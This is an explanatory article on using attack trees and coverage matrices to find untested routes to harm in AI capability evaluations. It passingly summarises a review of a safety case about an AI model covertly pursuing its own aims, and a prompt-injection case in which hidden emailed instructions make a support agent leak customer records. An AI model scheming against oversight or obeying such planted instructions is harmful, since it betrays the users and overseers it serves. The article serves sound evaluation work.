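# Attack trees and technique coverage matrices: listing the alternative routes to a harm and finding the untested ones

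## Why a test of one route says little about the goal

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks one harmful goal into the combinations of steps that reach it. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s. They also keep technique catalogues, which list known ways of carrying out each kind of step, and coverage matrices, which mark the techniques that somebody has tested. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities can use all three, because most harms can be reached by several routes and a test usually examines only one.

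### How a capability test narrows to one scenario

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make severe harm more likely, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers usually set a capability threshold at which misuse could occur and tie it to a score on the evaluation. If the model lacks the capability, they argue that misuse is implausible and that no mitigations are required.

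Nobody can test for "cyberattack" in general, so the designer has to narrow the question. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with the decision whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The example assumes that the decision maker worries only about insiders, meaning developers who work at the infrastructure. Insiders can already program and need little outside research on their target, so the test can leave out those two capabilities. It focuses instead on lateral movement, which means getting from one machine on a network to more important ones. The threshold is reached if the AI system writes code that moves laterally and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time.

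Each of these choices is sensible, and any test requires some like them, but the finished test leaves out other routes. An insider needs no lateral movement if they already have rights on the important machine or can talk a colleague into changing a setting. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that most threat models require several capabilities or have more than one path to harm. They advise testers to prioritize capabilities that are bottlenecks, are the hardest part of the work, or allow an attack to scale.

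If every route to the harm runs through one step, a test of that bottleneck covers them all. Meta relies on something close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's safety framework, under which Meta assesses whether a model can "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, described as "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway". The reviewers wanted Meta to set out the individual steps of each pathway, for instance with event trees or fault trees. That request seems right, since nobody can tell whether a step is essential without looking for ways around it.

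### The inference that fails

Suppose an attacker can reach a goal by route A, B or C. A test showing that a model cannot do route A leaves B and C untested, so it does not show that the model is no help in reaching the goal. To conclude that, the tester needs evidence against all three routes and some reason to think that there is no fourth. Success is easier to interpret, because getting an attacker through one complete route is enough to show that the model can help them reach the goal.

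Even on route A, a model's failure at a step closes the route only for attackers who cannot do that step themselves. A model that writes poor exploit code may still help a skilled exploit writer choose victims. Evaluators therefore speak of uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's chance of success, speed or reach, compared with the same attacker without it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an "inability argument", which reasons from a model's failures on tests to the conclusion that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In the worked example, the model must be unable to raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The evidence is poor performance on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks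 into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer also has to defend a separate premise, that it has chosen the right risk models, each of which is a combination of attacker, method and target.

To keep the work manageable, Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that cannot enable the basic scenarios is unlikely to enable harm by other routes. This works well enough when the other routes are harder versions of the same task, but less well when they call for different skills. Their own list of methods includes both spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one victim) and vulnerability discovery, and a model could be very good at the first and very bad at the second. They end by asking whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models, and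 say that dealing with this kind of uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for such arguments.

Google DeepMind used an argument of this type to claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, looks for ways to do severe harm without that much stealth and offers two historical cases. In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders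 into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Both cases were accidents, so they do not show that a model with bad intentions would find such a change or have the access to make it. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the $1 billion line that the reviewers drew for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike supports the point. But DeepMind claimed that top-level stealth is *necessary*, and one good counterexample is strong evidence against a claim of necessity. A single bad change that passed through ordinary controls was enough to cause severe harm, and tests of stealth, however well designed, could not have revealed that.

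Even within one route, results at one stage do not reliably predict results at another. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial language models on chemical and biological misuse. It measured what each model knows, how well its refusals hold up against repeated attempts to get round them, and how usable its dangerous answers are. Across models, the correlations between these measures ranged from about 0.33 to 0.56. The threat model is also limited to an attacker with general scientific literacy, access to the model through a commercial interface and no laboratory, and it excludes long-running autonomous agents. The results therefore give a fuller picture of one kind of misuse but do not cover the others.

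### Reading someone's encrypted mail

In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) used the example of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts e-mail. PGP encrypts each message with one cipher, IDEA, and encrypts the key to that message with another, RSA. The recipient's private RSA key is stored on the recipient's computer, protected by a passphrase. Users at the time worried about key length and whether to move from 1024-bit to 2048-bit RSA.

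Schneier drew the tree for the goal "read a message encrypted with PGP" and found that the length of the key hardly mattered. An attacker can capture the screen while the recipient reads the message, using a malicious program, a hidden camera or a receiver that picks up the monitor's stray radio signals. The attacker can also record the passphrase with a keyboard sniffer or guess it. A passphrase of eight random lower-case letters has about 2<sup>38</sup> possible combinations, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for an IDEA key. Schneier compared the longer key to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good.

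A cut-down version of the tree looks like this:

- Read the message (OR)
  - Film the screen while the recipient reads it
  - Decrypt a copy (AND)
    - Intercept the encrypted message
    - Undo the encryption (OR)
      - Break the cipher
      - Use the recipient's own key (AND)
        - Copy the private key file
        - Get the passphrase (OR)
          - Record it with a keyboard sniffer
          - Guess it

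A longer RSA key makes "break the cipher" harder and changes no other line. Someone who tested the cipher and found that an attacker could not break it would have learned about only one of the four ways to read the message.

According to the opinion of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey in *United States v. Nicodemo S. Scarfo, et al* (2001), FBI agents searched an office in January 1999 for evidence of illegal gambling and loansharking. On a computer they found an encrypted file named "Factors", which they could not open. They returned with further warrants, installed a device that logged keystrokes, and used it to get the passphrase and open the file. *PGP's Vulnerabilities Reveal the Truth about Security* (Schneier, 2001) points out that nobody had broken the algorithms of PGP, the encryption program, or found a flaw in it.

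Schneier also wrote in the same article that many attackers lack the motivation or the ability to bypass the cipher. An eavesdropper who taps a network cable and will never enter the house can attack only the cipher, so a test of the cipher shows nearly everything about whether that eavesdropper can reach the goal. A test of one route can therefore support a conclusion about the goal when the tester has named the attacker and checked that this attacker has no other way in.

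### The terms

The PGP tree is large enough to show the terms that go with attack trees.

| Term | Meaning | In the PGP tree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The harmful outcome at the top of the tree | Reading the message |
| Basic step | An action at the bottom, which the analyst breaks down no further | Guessing the passphrase |
| AND node | A point that needs all of its branches | Using the recipient's own key |
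| OR node | A point that needs any one of its branches | Getting the passphrase |
| Route | A smallest set of basic steps that together reach the goal; the technical literature says "minimal attack" | Intercepting the message and breaking the cipher |
| Substitute route | Another route to the same goal, which an attacker can take when the first is closed or too costly | Filming the screen |
| Closed route | A route with at least one step shown to be out of reach for the attacker, even with the model's help | The cipher-breaking route, for an attacker who cannot break the cipher |
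| Blocking set | A set of steps that contains at least one step of every route; in mathematics, a hitting set | Intercepting the message and filming the screen |

### What each tool is for

An attack tree shows which combinations of steps reach the goal. AND nodes group steps that an attacker must complete together, and OR nodes separate alternatives, so an analyst can see whether a failed step closes a route or leaves the attacker another branch to try. If the basic steps are given numbers, such as monetary costs, the analyst can also calculate, for example, the cheapest route. However, a tree includes only what its makers thought of, and nothing in it shows when a branch is missing.

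That is why it helps to consult a technique catalogue, which lists the methods people already know about. The best-known is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE compiles from reports of real intrusions into computer networks. It sorts attackers' behaviour into three levels, where a tactic is the attacker's purpose at a stage, a technique is a general method of achieving it, and a procedure is one specific way of carrying out that method. Obtaining someone's credentials is a tactic, capturing what they type is a technique, and the FBI's device on Scarfo's computer would count as a procedure. In the textbook chapter *Attack Trees*, Shostack (2014) tells the analyst to ask of every node "is there another way that could happen?" and suggests libraries of known attacks as one check on the answer.

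The coverage matrix is a table that shows which of these steps or techniques anyone has tested, and how well each test covers its step. Step coverage is the share of listed steps or techniques that have at least one test. A tester who checks every basic step in the PGP tree except filming the screen has a step coverage of five in six, but has left one complete route untested.

### Where the tools came from

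Attack trees descend from fault trees, a method for preventing accidents that Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived in 1962. Engineers first used fault trees successfully on the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a manual for aircraft designers, explains how to build one. The designer starts from the event that must not happen and works down through its causes. If a cause would bring about the event above it by itself, the designer connects it with an OR gate. Otherwise, the designer works out which causes are together necessary and sufficient, and joins them with an AND gate.

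Attack trees use the same logic as fault trees, but the events at the bottom of the tree are attackers' choices rather than part failures. Parts fail at rates that engineers can measure, and strengthening an aircraft's landing gear does not make its fuel line more likely to leak. A burglar who finds a new lock on the door, however, is more likely to try the window. Blocking the most probable attack therefore does not remove its full share of the risk, as removing a cause in a fault tree would, because some of that risk moves to the substitute routes.

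Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace the use of such trees in security to Weiss, who published "threat logic trees" in 1991. In Weiss's example, the goal was to gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer, and the branches included breaking into the computer centre, corrupting an operator and looking over the administrator's shoulder. Amoroso described similar "threat trees" in a 1994 textbook. According to Kordy and colleagues, the name "attack tree" first appeared in 1998, in Salter, Saydjari and colleagues' *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*. That paper came out of a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, according to *Attack Tree Origins*, a short history by Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software. Salter and colleagues described each adversary by resources, access and tolerance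 for risk, and called for countermeasures only against attacks that suited those resources and the adversary's objectives. Schneier, one of the paper's four authors, then popularised the idea through talks and the 1999 article, and often gets sole credit for it. By 2012 there were more than thirty related methods.

The catalogues developed separately and later. In 2011 analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published the "cyber kill chain", which divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. The attacker must complete every stage, so the chain is equivalent to a single AND node, and a defender who blocks any stage stops that intrusion. The chain gives little information about how many ways there are to complete each stage. MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 and released it to the public in 2015. It lists these alternatives in a grid, with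 a column for each tactic and the known techniques for that tactic underneath. Defenders began colouring in the cells for techniques they could detect, which produced the coverage matrices that testers now borrow.

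## Building an attack tree for one harm

In Schneier's method for building attack trees, the analyst lists an attacker's possible goals and starts a separate tree for each. The analyst adds every attack they can think of under each goal, repeats this under each attack, and then asks someone else to add more. This can take several months, and Schneier admitted that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack.

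The recipe leaves many choices to the analyst, including how to word the goal, which attacker to assume and how finely to divide the steps. A small example shows how much they matter. An imaginary company requires two people to approve every payment, and the analyst wants to know how a fraudulent payment could leave its account.

### Word the goal as an outcome

The top of the tree should read "a fraudulent payment leaves the company's account", not "trick the accounts department with a fake email". An analyst who starts from the fake email will list many kinds of email but have nowhere in the tree for a phone call, a stolen login or a bribe.

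*On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (Mantel and Probst, 2019) describes an attacker's goal as reaching a "bad state", and the analyst defines the goal by deciding which states are bad. A state in which money has been stolen, for example, is bad regardless of how it was stolen. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email and databases on someone's behalf. Each tree has an asset and the harm to it at the top, such as customers' personal data leaving a company's database, and the methods of causing that harm further down.

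The wording must also define when the attacker has succeeded. Mantel and Probst describe a bank robbery in four actions: Eva enters the bank, draws a pistol, takes $1 million and leaves. In their second version, Eva enters, leaves, draws the pistol, puts it away, goes back in, applies for a loan, takes $1 million and leaves. All four actions still happen in the right order and Eva has the money, so a loose definition of success counts this as a robbery, even though she now owes the bank $1 million. Mantel and Probst therefore want the analyst to decide whether other actions may come between the steps, whether the goal must stay achieved or only be achieved for a moment, and how closely the result must follow from the attack.

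The shape of the payment tree depends on how long the goal must hold, because banks can sometimes recall a fraudulent payment. If the goal is only that the money leaves the account, a recall makes no difference. If the attacker must also keep the money, every route needs one more step, moving the money out of the bank's reach before the payment is recalled, and all the routes share that bottleneck. The example keeps the simpler goal, that the money leaves the account.

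### Describe the attacker

Different attackers can use different parts of the same tree. Schneier's examples are bored graduate students, who usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone, and organised criminals, who will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison. The UK Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* (2025) puts an assessment of attackers' motivation, intent and capability before the modelling.

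The attackers in the payment example are a small criminal group working from another country. They have ordinary computer skills, no company login, enough money for one bribe, and access to the AI model that the evaluator wants to test.

Ruling out steps because attackers lack the skill needs more care than ruling them out for lack of money or access, because the model might supply the missing skill, and the evaluator is trying to find out whether it does. For example, criminals with ordinary skills can't exploit a flaw in payment software on their own, but an analyst who struck out that step would miss the chance to test whether the model enables them to do it. Van hamme and colleagues avoid this mistake by first dropping attackers who have no motive or no realistic way to reach the system, and comparing skill with difficulty only later, one step at a time. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*,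 also advises marking an impossible step instead of deleting it, so that later readers can see that somebody considered it and can test whether it really is impossible.

### Split the goal with two questions

The analyst can build the rest of the tree by asking "what else would do?" and "what else is needed?" Answers to "what else would do?" are alternatives, so they go under an OR node. Answers to "what else is needed?" go under an AND node.

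Suppose the analyst first thinks of a fake email from a supplier. The attackers would also need to know which suppliers the company pays and who approves the payments. The analyst then looks for a substitute for the email, which might be a phone call in an executive's voice. Both methods persuade staff to make the payment themselves, so the analyst next looks for other ways to get the payment made and adds them at the top of the tree. The attackers could get into the payment system and make the payment, either with a login that they obtain by deception or through a flaw in the software, but they would also need to pass the second approval. Or they could bribe an employee.

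- A fraudulent payment leaves the company's account (OR)
  - Persuade staff to make the payment (AND)
    - **a.** Learn who approves payments and which suppliers the company pays
    - Make the request believable (OR)
      - **b.** Write a convincing supplier email
      - **c.** Imitate an executive's voice
  - Make the payment from inside the payment system (AND)
    - Get into the system (OR)
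      - **d.** Obtain a login by deception
      - **e.** Exploit a flaw in the payment software
    - **f.** Pass the second approval
  - **g.** Bribe an employee

In one line, the tree is (a AND (b OR c)) OR ((d OR e) AND f) OR g.

Step f appears in only one branch, on the assumption that staff at this company who believe the request, or who have taken a bribe, will get the payment through both approvals themselves. If a bribed employee could not get a colleague to approve the payment, the bribery branch would need step f too.

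An analyst who runs out of ideas can use a generic list to find more. Shostack suggests dividing attacks on a system into physical access, subverting software and subverting a person. Considering physical access reveals a branch missing from the payment tree, in which an intruder uses an unlocked office computer. The analyst can leave this branch out because these attackers work from abroad, but should write that reason next to the tree.

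### Decide where to stop

An analyst could divide steps indefinitely, but for capability testing it makes sense to stop when each step is small enough to examine with one test.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) set out rules of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the non-profit SaferAI. They split a stage of an attack into separate techniques when AI ability has to be measured differently for each one. They leave the stage whole if attackers nearly always succeed at it, since more detail would hardly change the result, or if nobody knows how the attacker would go about it, which is common with state hackers. By these rules, the supplier email and the executive's voice should be separate steps, because a writing test gives little evidence of how well an AI can imitate voices. The many kinds of software flaw can stay together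 in step e if one set of hacking tasks covers them reasonably well.

Stopping too early hides alternatives, as a case from Van hamme and colleagues shows. They drew a tree for a small business that uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, to help with customer support. In one scenario, a malicious customer emails hidden instructions that make the agent look up other customers' records and send them out. The attacker needs to manipulate the agent AND get the data out. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access blocks one way of getting the data out, but the agent can still email the data or put it into the web address of an image that the owner's messaging app loads automatically. The risk rating therefore stayed at "very high" with the sandbox on. If the analysts had stopped at "get the data out", they could easily have concluded that the sandbox blocked the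 whole step.

### Pass the tree to a second analyst

The Government Security Group recommends getting feedback from security professionals who took no part in the original workshops. This probably works best if the reviewer draws their own tree before seeing the existing one, since a finished tree influences where people look. Comparing the two trees then reveals branches that appear in only one of them.

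Groups seem to be better at gathering ideas for a tree than at organising them. Shostack describes a team that made threat trees for the US Election Assistance Commission. The team gathered a very large set of problems through a literature review, brainstorming and original research, then tried to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session. This failed, and individuals organised the trees instead. This is only one case, but it suggests collecting ideas from many people and having one or two people organise them.

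Even then, the analysts may miss a route. Shostack's example is a safe that a burglar opens by pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer. Asking how to open a safe without the combination may not bring that idea to mind.

### Faults that change the conclusion

The most obvious fault in an attack tree is starting with a method as the goal, which leaves out whole branches. Other faults are harder to see in a finished tree.

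One mistake is to draw an AND as an OR. Shostack gives an outline that lists "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" under "attack voting equipment" without showing that the attacker needs both. A reader who takes them for alternatives will think that knowledge alone is enough. If an analyst made this mistake with step a of the payment tree, any model that could find out who approves payments would appear to have completed a route, and the tester would raise a false alarm.

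The opposite mistake, joining d and e with AND, is more dangerous because a model's failure to exploit the software would then seem to rule out the whole branch, even though a login obtained by deception would still work. Shostack advises readers to use OR trees, which is reasonable for finding threats, but testers also need AND nodes to see which failures rule out a route.

Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages, is a way to carry out steps b and d of the payment tree. If an analyst also added "phishing" as a fourth branch at the top, the branches would overlap. A tester with a result for "phishing" would not know which route it belonged to, and might count it more than once. Defining each step by what the attackers have at the end of it helps. After b, they have an email that staff will believe, and after d, they have a login. The same writing skill may still help with both steps,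 so a model that gets better at one will probably get better at the other.

**Unnoticed assumptions can leave routes out of the tree.** Shostack reproduces a tree from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which draws on experience of exposing fraud by insiders. It includes non-existent employees on the payroll and bills from shell companies. Either can make a fraudulent payment leave the account, but the payment tree omits both because the analyst assumed that the attackers were outsiders and so overlooked employees who can invent a supplier without being bribed.

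The harm may also happen without an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues describe an agent that responds to a routine request by changing a database, but leaves out the condition that limits which records to change. This could corrupt customers' bookings and trigger mistaken refunds. If the company is worried about paying out money it never meant to pay, both the dishonest employee and the faulty agent belong in the tree. Leaving them out is fine if the tree is titled "fraud by outsiders", but without that label a reader will reasonably think it covers every kind of fraud.

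### Check the tree against a model of the system

Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017) worked out what it would take to prove that an attack tree is correct. In *Is my attack tree correct?*, they compare the tree with a transition system, which lists every state a system can be in and every possible move between them.

Audinot and colleagues use the example of a two-room building, where an attacker outside wants to reach a safe in the inner room without being seen by a camera. The attacker can climb through a window, if it is open, or collect two keys, unlock two doors and switch off the camera on the way. Audinot and colleagues replace each short label, such as "enter through the window", with a condition for the state before the step and another for the state after it. A computer can then find every path through the building that fits a goal and compare these with the paths that fit the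 branches below that goal in the tree.

Let *P* be the set of paths that achieve a goal and *B* the set of paths that its branches describe. Audinot and colleagues define four properties:

| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | *B* ∩ *P* ≠ ∅ | At least one path in the branches achieves the goal |
| Under-Match | *B* ⊆ *P* | Every path in the branches achieves the goal, but some ways of achieving it may be missing |
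| Over-Match | *B* ⊇ *P* | The branches include every way of achieving the goal, but may also include paths that don't achieve it |
| Match | *B* = *P* | The branches describe exactly the ways of achieving the goal |

Suppose that the inner room also has a window in the roof, and that both branches of the tree apply only when this window is shut. Every path in the tree still gets the attacker to the safe unseen, so the tree has Under-Match. It lacks Over-Match because an attacker could come in through the roof.

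Under-Match is enough for finding one working attack, but arguing from a model's failures requires Over-Match, because a single missing path can invalidate the argument. Mantel and Probst similarly distinguish a correct tree, in which every attack succeeds in at least one possible run of the system, from a complete tree, which contains every attack that could succeed.

Audinot and colleagues expect that trees made by people will rarely have the Match property throughout, and they treat Meet as the minimum. The time needed to check a node grows manageably with the size of the problem for OR nodes and for AND nodes whose steps come in a fixed order. For AND nodes whose steps can come in any order, even checking Meet is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

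The larger obstacle is getting a correct description of the system, because the programs that generate attack trees automatically are easy to use once somebody has one. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) surveys these programs. One of them, ATSyRA, works from descriptions of buildings, with their doors, keys and alarms. The European project TREsPASS modelled organisations as sets of locations, people, objects and rules about who may do what.

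A company could probably describe part of its payment process in this way, including who holds logins and which approvals the software requires. That would help to check the branch (d OR e) AND f, but would not help much with steps b and c, because nobody can list every circumstance in which an accountant will believe a voice on the phone. Biological harms are even harder to describe this way, since success may depend on practical skill and on how living material behaves. For most harms of this kind, an evaluator cannot prove that a tree is complete and has to look for missing branches in other ways.

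Even a successful proof depends on the analyst's model of the building. If that model omits the roof window, an attack tree that omits it will still pass every check.

### Say exactly what each step means

Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, make a more basic criticism. An ontology, in their sense, is an explicit account of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. They compared attack trees with an existing ontology of risk and identified four shortcomings:

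- Nodes and connections are ambiguous.
- The notation has no place for important concepts such as vulnerabilities, assets and the people who stand to lose something.
- Analysts get little guidance on how to break a goal down.
- It is hard to combine attack trees with other data and other methods of risk assessment.

Oliveira and colleagues give the example of a published tree about an industrial control system. To compromise the system, the attacker must achieve "Incorrect estimates to customers", and one way to do that is "Database". A database is an object, so the reader has to guess what the attacker does to it. They also argue that formal checks like those of Audinot and colleagues only move the ambiguity from the tree to the model of the system.

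They also suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that two people who separately draw a tree for the same scenario will produce completely different trees. Wideł and colleagues make the milder claim that experts' trees for the same system may differ in size, structure and even the attacks they include. Even the milder claim is a problem for evaluators, because "we tested every route" may then depend on who drew the tree.

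Oliveira and colleagues propose that analysts describe risks in a language based on an ontology and then extract attack trees from the resulting database. This should make the steps clearer, but they don't show that it leads analysts to miss fewer attacks. Analysts can get some of the benefit by writing each step as a full sentence. "Bribe an employee" could become "the group pays an employee, who gets a fraudulent payment through both approvals". A second analyst can then see the assumption and ask whether such an employee exists.

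### Trees for a whole class of targets

The payment tree describes one company, but a decision to release an AI model affects many. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate how much AI adds to the risk for whole classes of target, such as small businesses facing ransomware. They considered drawing an attack tree for a typical network in each class but decided against it for three reasons.

They first object that one network cannot represent the class, because AI may help attackers much more against some networks than others. The payment tree has the same weakness, because some companies release payments on a single approval and so skip step f.

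They also point out that data are sparse for any specific network. This is a serious problem for putting a probability on every step, but less of one for listing the routes and marking each step as possible or impossible.

Finally, a detailed tree may require more expert estimates than anyone could collect, particularly if success at one step changes the chance of success at another. The payment tree's seven steps would need only seven probabilities if they were independent, but 2<sup>7</sup> − 1 = 127 if every step could depend on all the others. With the same dependence, a tree with 20 steps would need more than a million. An analyst studying AI would need a new set of estimates for each level of AI ability.

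Murray and colleagues used a coarser model. They defined nine scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack. For each scenario, they went through the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and generally kept those whose failure would defeat the whole attack. Each tactic gets one probability of success, even if the attacker uses it several times, and the attack succeeds only if every tactic does. The model is therefore close to a single AND node, although they split some tactics into alternative techniques. They acknowledge that it ignores partial success and tactics that help an attacker but aren't essential.

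A model like this can answer broad questions, such as whether AI adds more to the expected harm from ransomware than from espionage, or which stage of an attack AI helps with most. The model is much less useful for finding substitute routes. If it gives "initial access", meaning getting into the network, a single probability, that number covers both deceptive emails and software flaws, and readers can't tell from it whether an attacker who fails with one could switch to the other.

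For capability tests, it seems better to keep the alternative routes in the tree and describe the target only in general terms. The seven steps of the payment tree would make sense at many companies. The analyst can then list the features of a company that would change the tree, such as whether payments need a second approval, whether staff accept instructions by phone and whether outsiders can reach the payment software over the internet. Three yes-or-no features give at most eight versions of the tree, few enough to check by hand.

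## Calculating the alternative routes

The payment tree has seven basic steps, so the attackers could carry out any of 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 sets of steps. The analyst finds the sets that reach the goal and discards any that would still reach it with a step removed. The remaining sets are the routes, and the analyst can then see which is cheapest and which others remain if it is blocked.

### Which sets of steps succeed

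A *structure function* gives the answer for any set of steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, define it as a function f(v, A), where v is a point in the tree and A is the set of basic steps that the attackers complete. Its value is 1 if those steps achieve v, and 0 if they don't:

- If v is a basic step, f(v, A) = 1 when v is in A.
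- If v is an OR node, f(v, A) = 1 when f(u, A) = 1 for at least one branch u of v.
- If v is an AND node, f(v, A) = 1 when f(u, A) = 1 for every branch u of v.

Suppose the attackers can learn who approves payments (a), obtain a login by deception (d) and exploit the payment software (e). They can't persuade the staff, because they have no believable request (b or c). They can get into the payment system in two ways but can't pass the second approval (f), and they haven't bribed anyone (g). The function is therefore 0 at the top of the tree, although the attackers can do three of the seven steps, whereas it would be 1 if they could do only g.

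Of the 128 sets, 103 reach the goal, but most include steps that the attackers don't need. The set {a, b, d}, for example, needs only a and b. A route is a successful set that fails if any one of its steps is removed. In a tree with only AND and OR nodes, an extra step never turns success into failure, so a set succeeds exactly when it contains at least one route. This simplifies real attacks, in which a clumsy phishing email could put staff on their guard against a later phone call.

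### Deriving the five routes

Nobody has to check all 128 sets. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, show how to build the list from the bottom of the tree upwards. Write R(v) for the routes to a point v. A basic step has one route, which is the step itself. An OR node collects the routes of its branches, and an AND node combines them in every possible pairing:

- R(x OR y) = R(x) ∪ R(y)
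- R(x AND y) = {A ∪ B : A ∈ R(x), B ∈ R(y)}

For the payment tree, the work goes as follows:

1. "Make the request believable" is b OR c, which gives {b} and {c}.
2. "Persuade staff to make the payment" joins each of these with a, which gives {a, b} and {a, c}.
3. "Get into the system" is d OR e, which gives {d} and {e}.
4. "Make the payment from inside the payment system" joins each of these with f, which gives {d, f} and {e, f}.
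5. "Bribe an employee" gives {g}.
6. The goal is an OR node, so it collects all five: {a, b}, {a, c}, {d, f}, {e, f} and {g}.

The list also helps analysts compare trees. A second analyst might divide the payment tree by whether any employee knows about the fraud, and draw a tree that looks quite different. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two trees have the same list exactly when a pair of simple rearrangement rules can turn one into the other. If the two analysts' lists match, their trees differ only in layout; otherwise, at least one list has a route that the other lacks.

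### The cheapest route and the next one

Suppose step a costs the attackers $4,000, b $500, c $3,000, d $1,000, e $20,000, f $8,000 and g $30,000. The cost of each route is the sum of the costs of its steps.

| Route | What the attackers do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | Research the company and send a supplier email | $4,500 |
| {a, c} | Research the company and imitate an executive's voice | $7,000 |
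| {d, f} | Obtain a login by deception and pass the second approval | $9,000 |
| {e, f} | Exploit the payment software and pass the second approval | $28,000 |
| {g} | Bribe an employee | $30,000 |

Schneier's shortcut for finding the lowest cost is to add the costs at each AND node and take the cheapest branch at each OR node. Persuading staff costs $4,000 + min($500, $3,000) = $4,500, paying from inside the system costs min($1,000, $20,000) + $8,000 = $9,000, and bribery costs $30,000. The lowest of the three is $4,500, as in the table.

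The shortcut is quick because it visits each point in the tree once, but it discards the more expensive alternatives as it moves up. Those alternatives matter as soon as a route closes. If the attackers can no longer write a convincing supplier email (b), the cheapest route rises only from $4,500 to $7,000, because they can phone instead. If they can't find out who approves payments (a), both kinds of persuasion fail and the cheapest route rises to $9,000. Closing f also removes two routes, but neither was the cheapest, so the minimum stays at $4,500.

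Schneier makes the same point with a tree for opening a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person more, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker could get in another way for that amount, presumably by hiring thugs to threaten the person.

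The same bottom-up method works for other measures with different rules. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list several:

| Measure | At an AND node | At an OR node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Add | Take the smallest |
| Shortest time, with steps one after another | Add | Take the smallest |
| Shortest time, with steps in parallel | Take the largest | Take the smallest |
| Lowest skill | Take the largest | Take the smallest |
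| Chance of the likeliest single route | Multiply | Take the largest |

Mauw and Oostdijk showed when the bottom-up calculation is sure to give the same answer as the list of routes. The main condition is that the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule, as addition does over taking the minimum. For example, 4,000 + min(500, 3,000) equals min(4,500, 7,000). Their example of a measure that fails is the cost of defending against every attack, found by adding up the cost of the cheapest step to block on each route. In the payment tree, if a is the cheapest step to block on both {a, b} and {a, c}, its cost is counted twice.

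Different measures can rank the routes very differently. Suppose the steps need these levels of skill on a scale from 1 to 5: a 2, b 1, c 3, d 2, e 5, f 3 and g 1. Bribery is then the most expensive route but also the easiest. An analyst who cares about both measures can calculate the *Pareto front*, which leaves out any route that another route beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. Here the front contains only {a, b} and {g}. It is a good summary of the attackers' best options today, but it leaves out {a, c}, the cheapest substitute if the supplier email fails.

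Analysts may also want to keep only the routes that an attacker can afford. With a budget of $10,000, the attackers have three routes. When the question sets only an upper limit, the analyst can safely delete every point in the tree that costs more than the limit. Deleting points doesn't work for every question, as Mauw and Oostdijk show. Suppose an analyst wants the routes that cost between $5,000 and $10,000. Deleting every point outside that range would remove a, which costs $4,000, and therefore lose {a, c}, which costs $7,000 and belongs in the answer. It is safer to list the routes first and then filter the list.

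### When attackers can try several routes

Probability needs more care because it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Murray and colleagues distinguish an OR, where the attacker can attempt all the alternatives in one attack, from a CHOICE, where any alternative would be enough but the attacker can attempt only one.

Suppose that three routes have chances of success of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that these are independent. Attackers who can try everything fail only if all three routes fail, so their chance of success is

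1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496.

An attacker with a single attempt has a 0.3 chance of success if they know which route is best, and a 0.2 chance if they choose at random.

| | Can try everything (OR) | One attempt at the best route (CHOICE) |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes open | 0.496 | 0.3 |
| Best route closed | 0.28 | 0.2 |

A tester who examined only the best route would therefore underestimate attackers who can try every route. In either case, closing the best route removes less than half of the attackers' chance of success. Weak routes also add up. Attackers who can try ten independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, have a chance of about 0.65 of succeeding on at least one.

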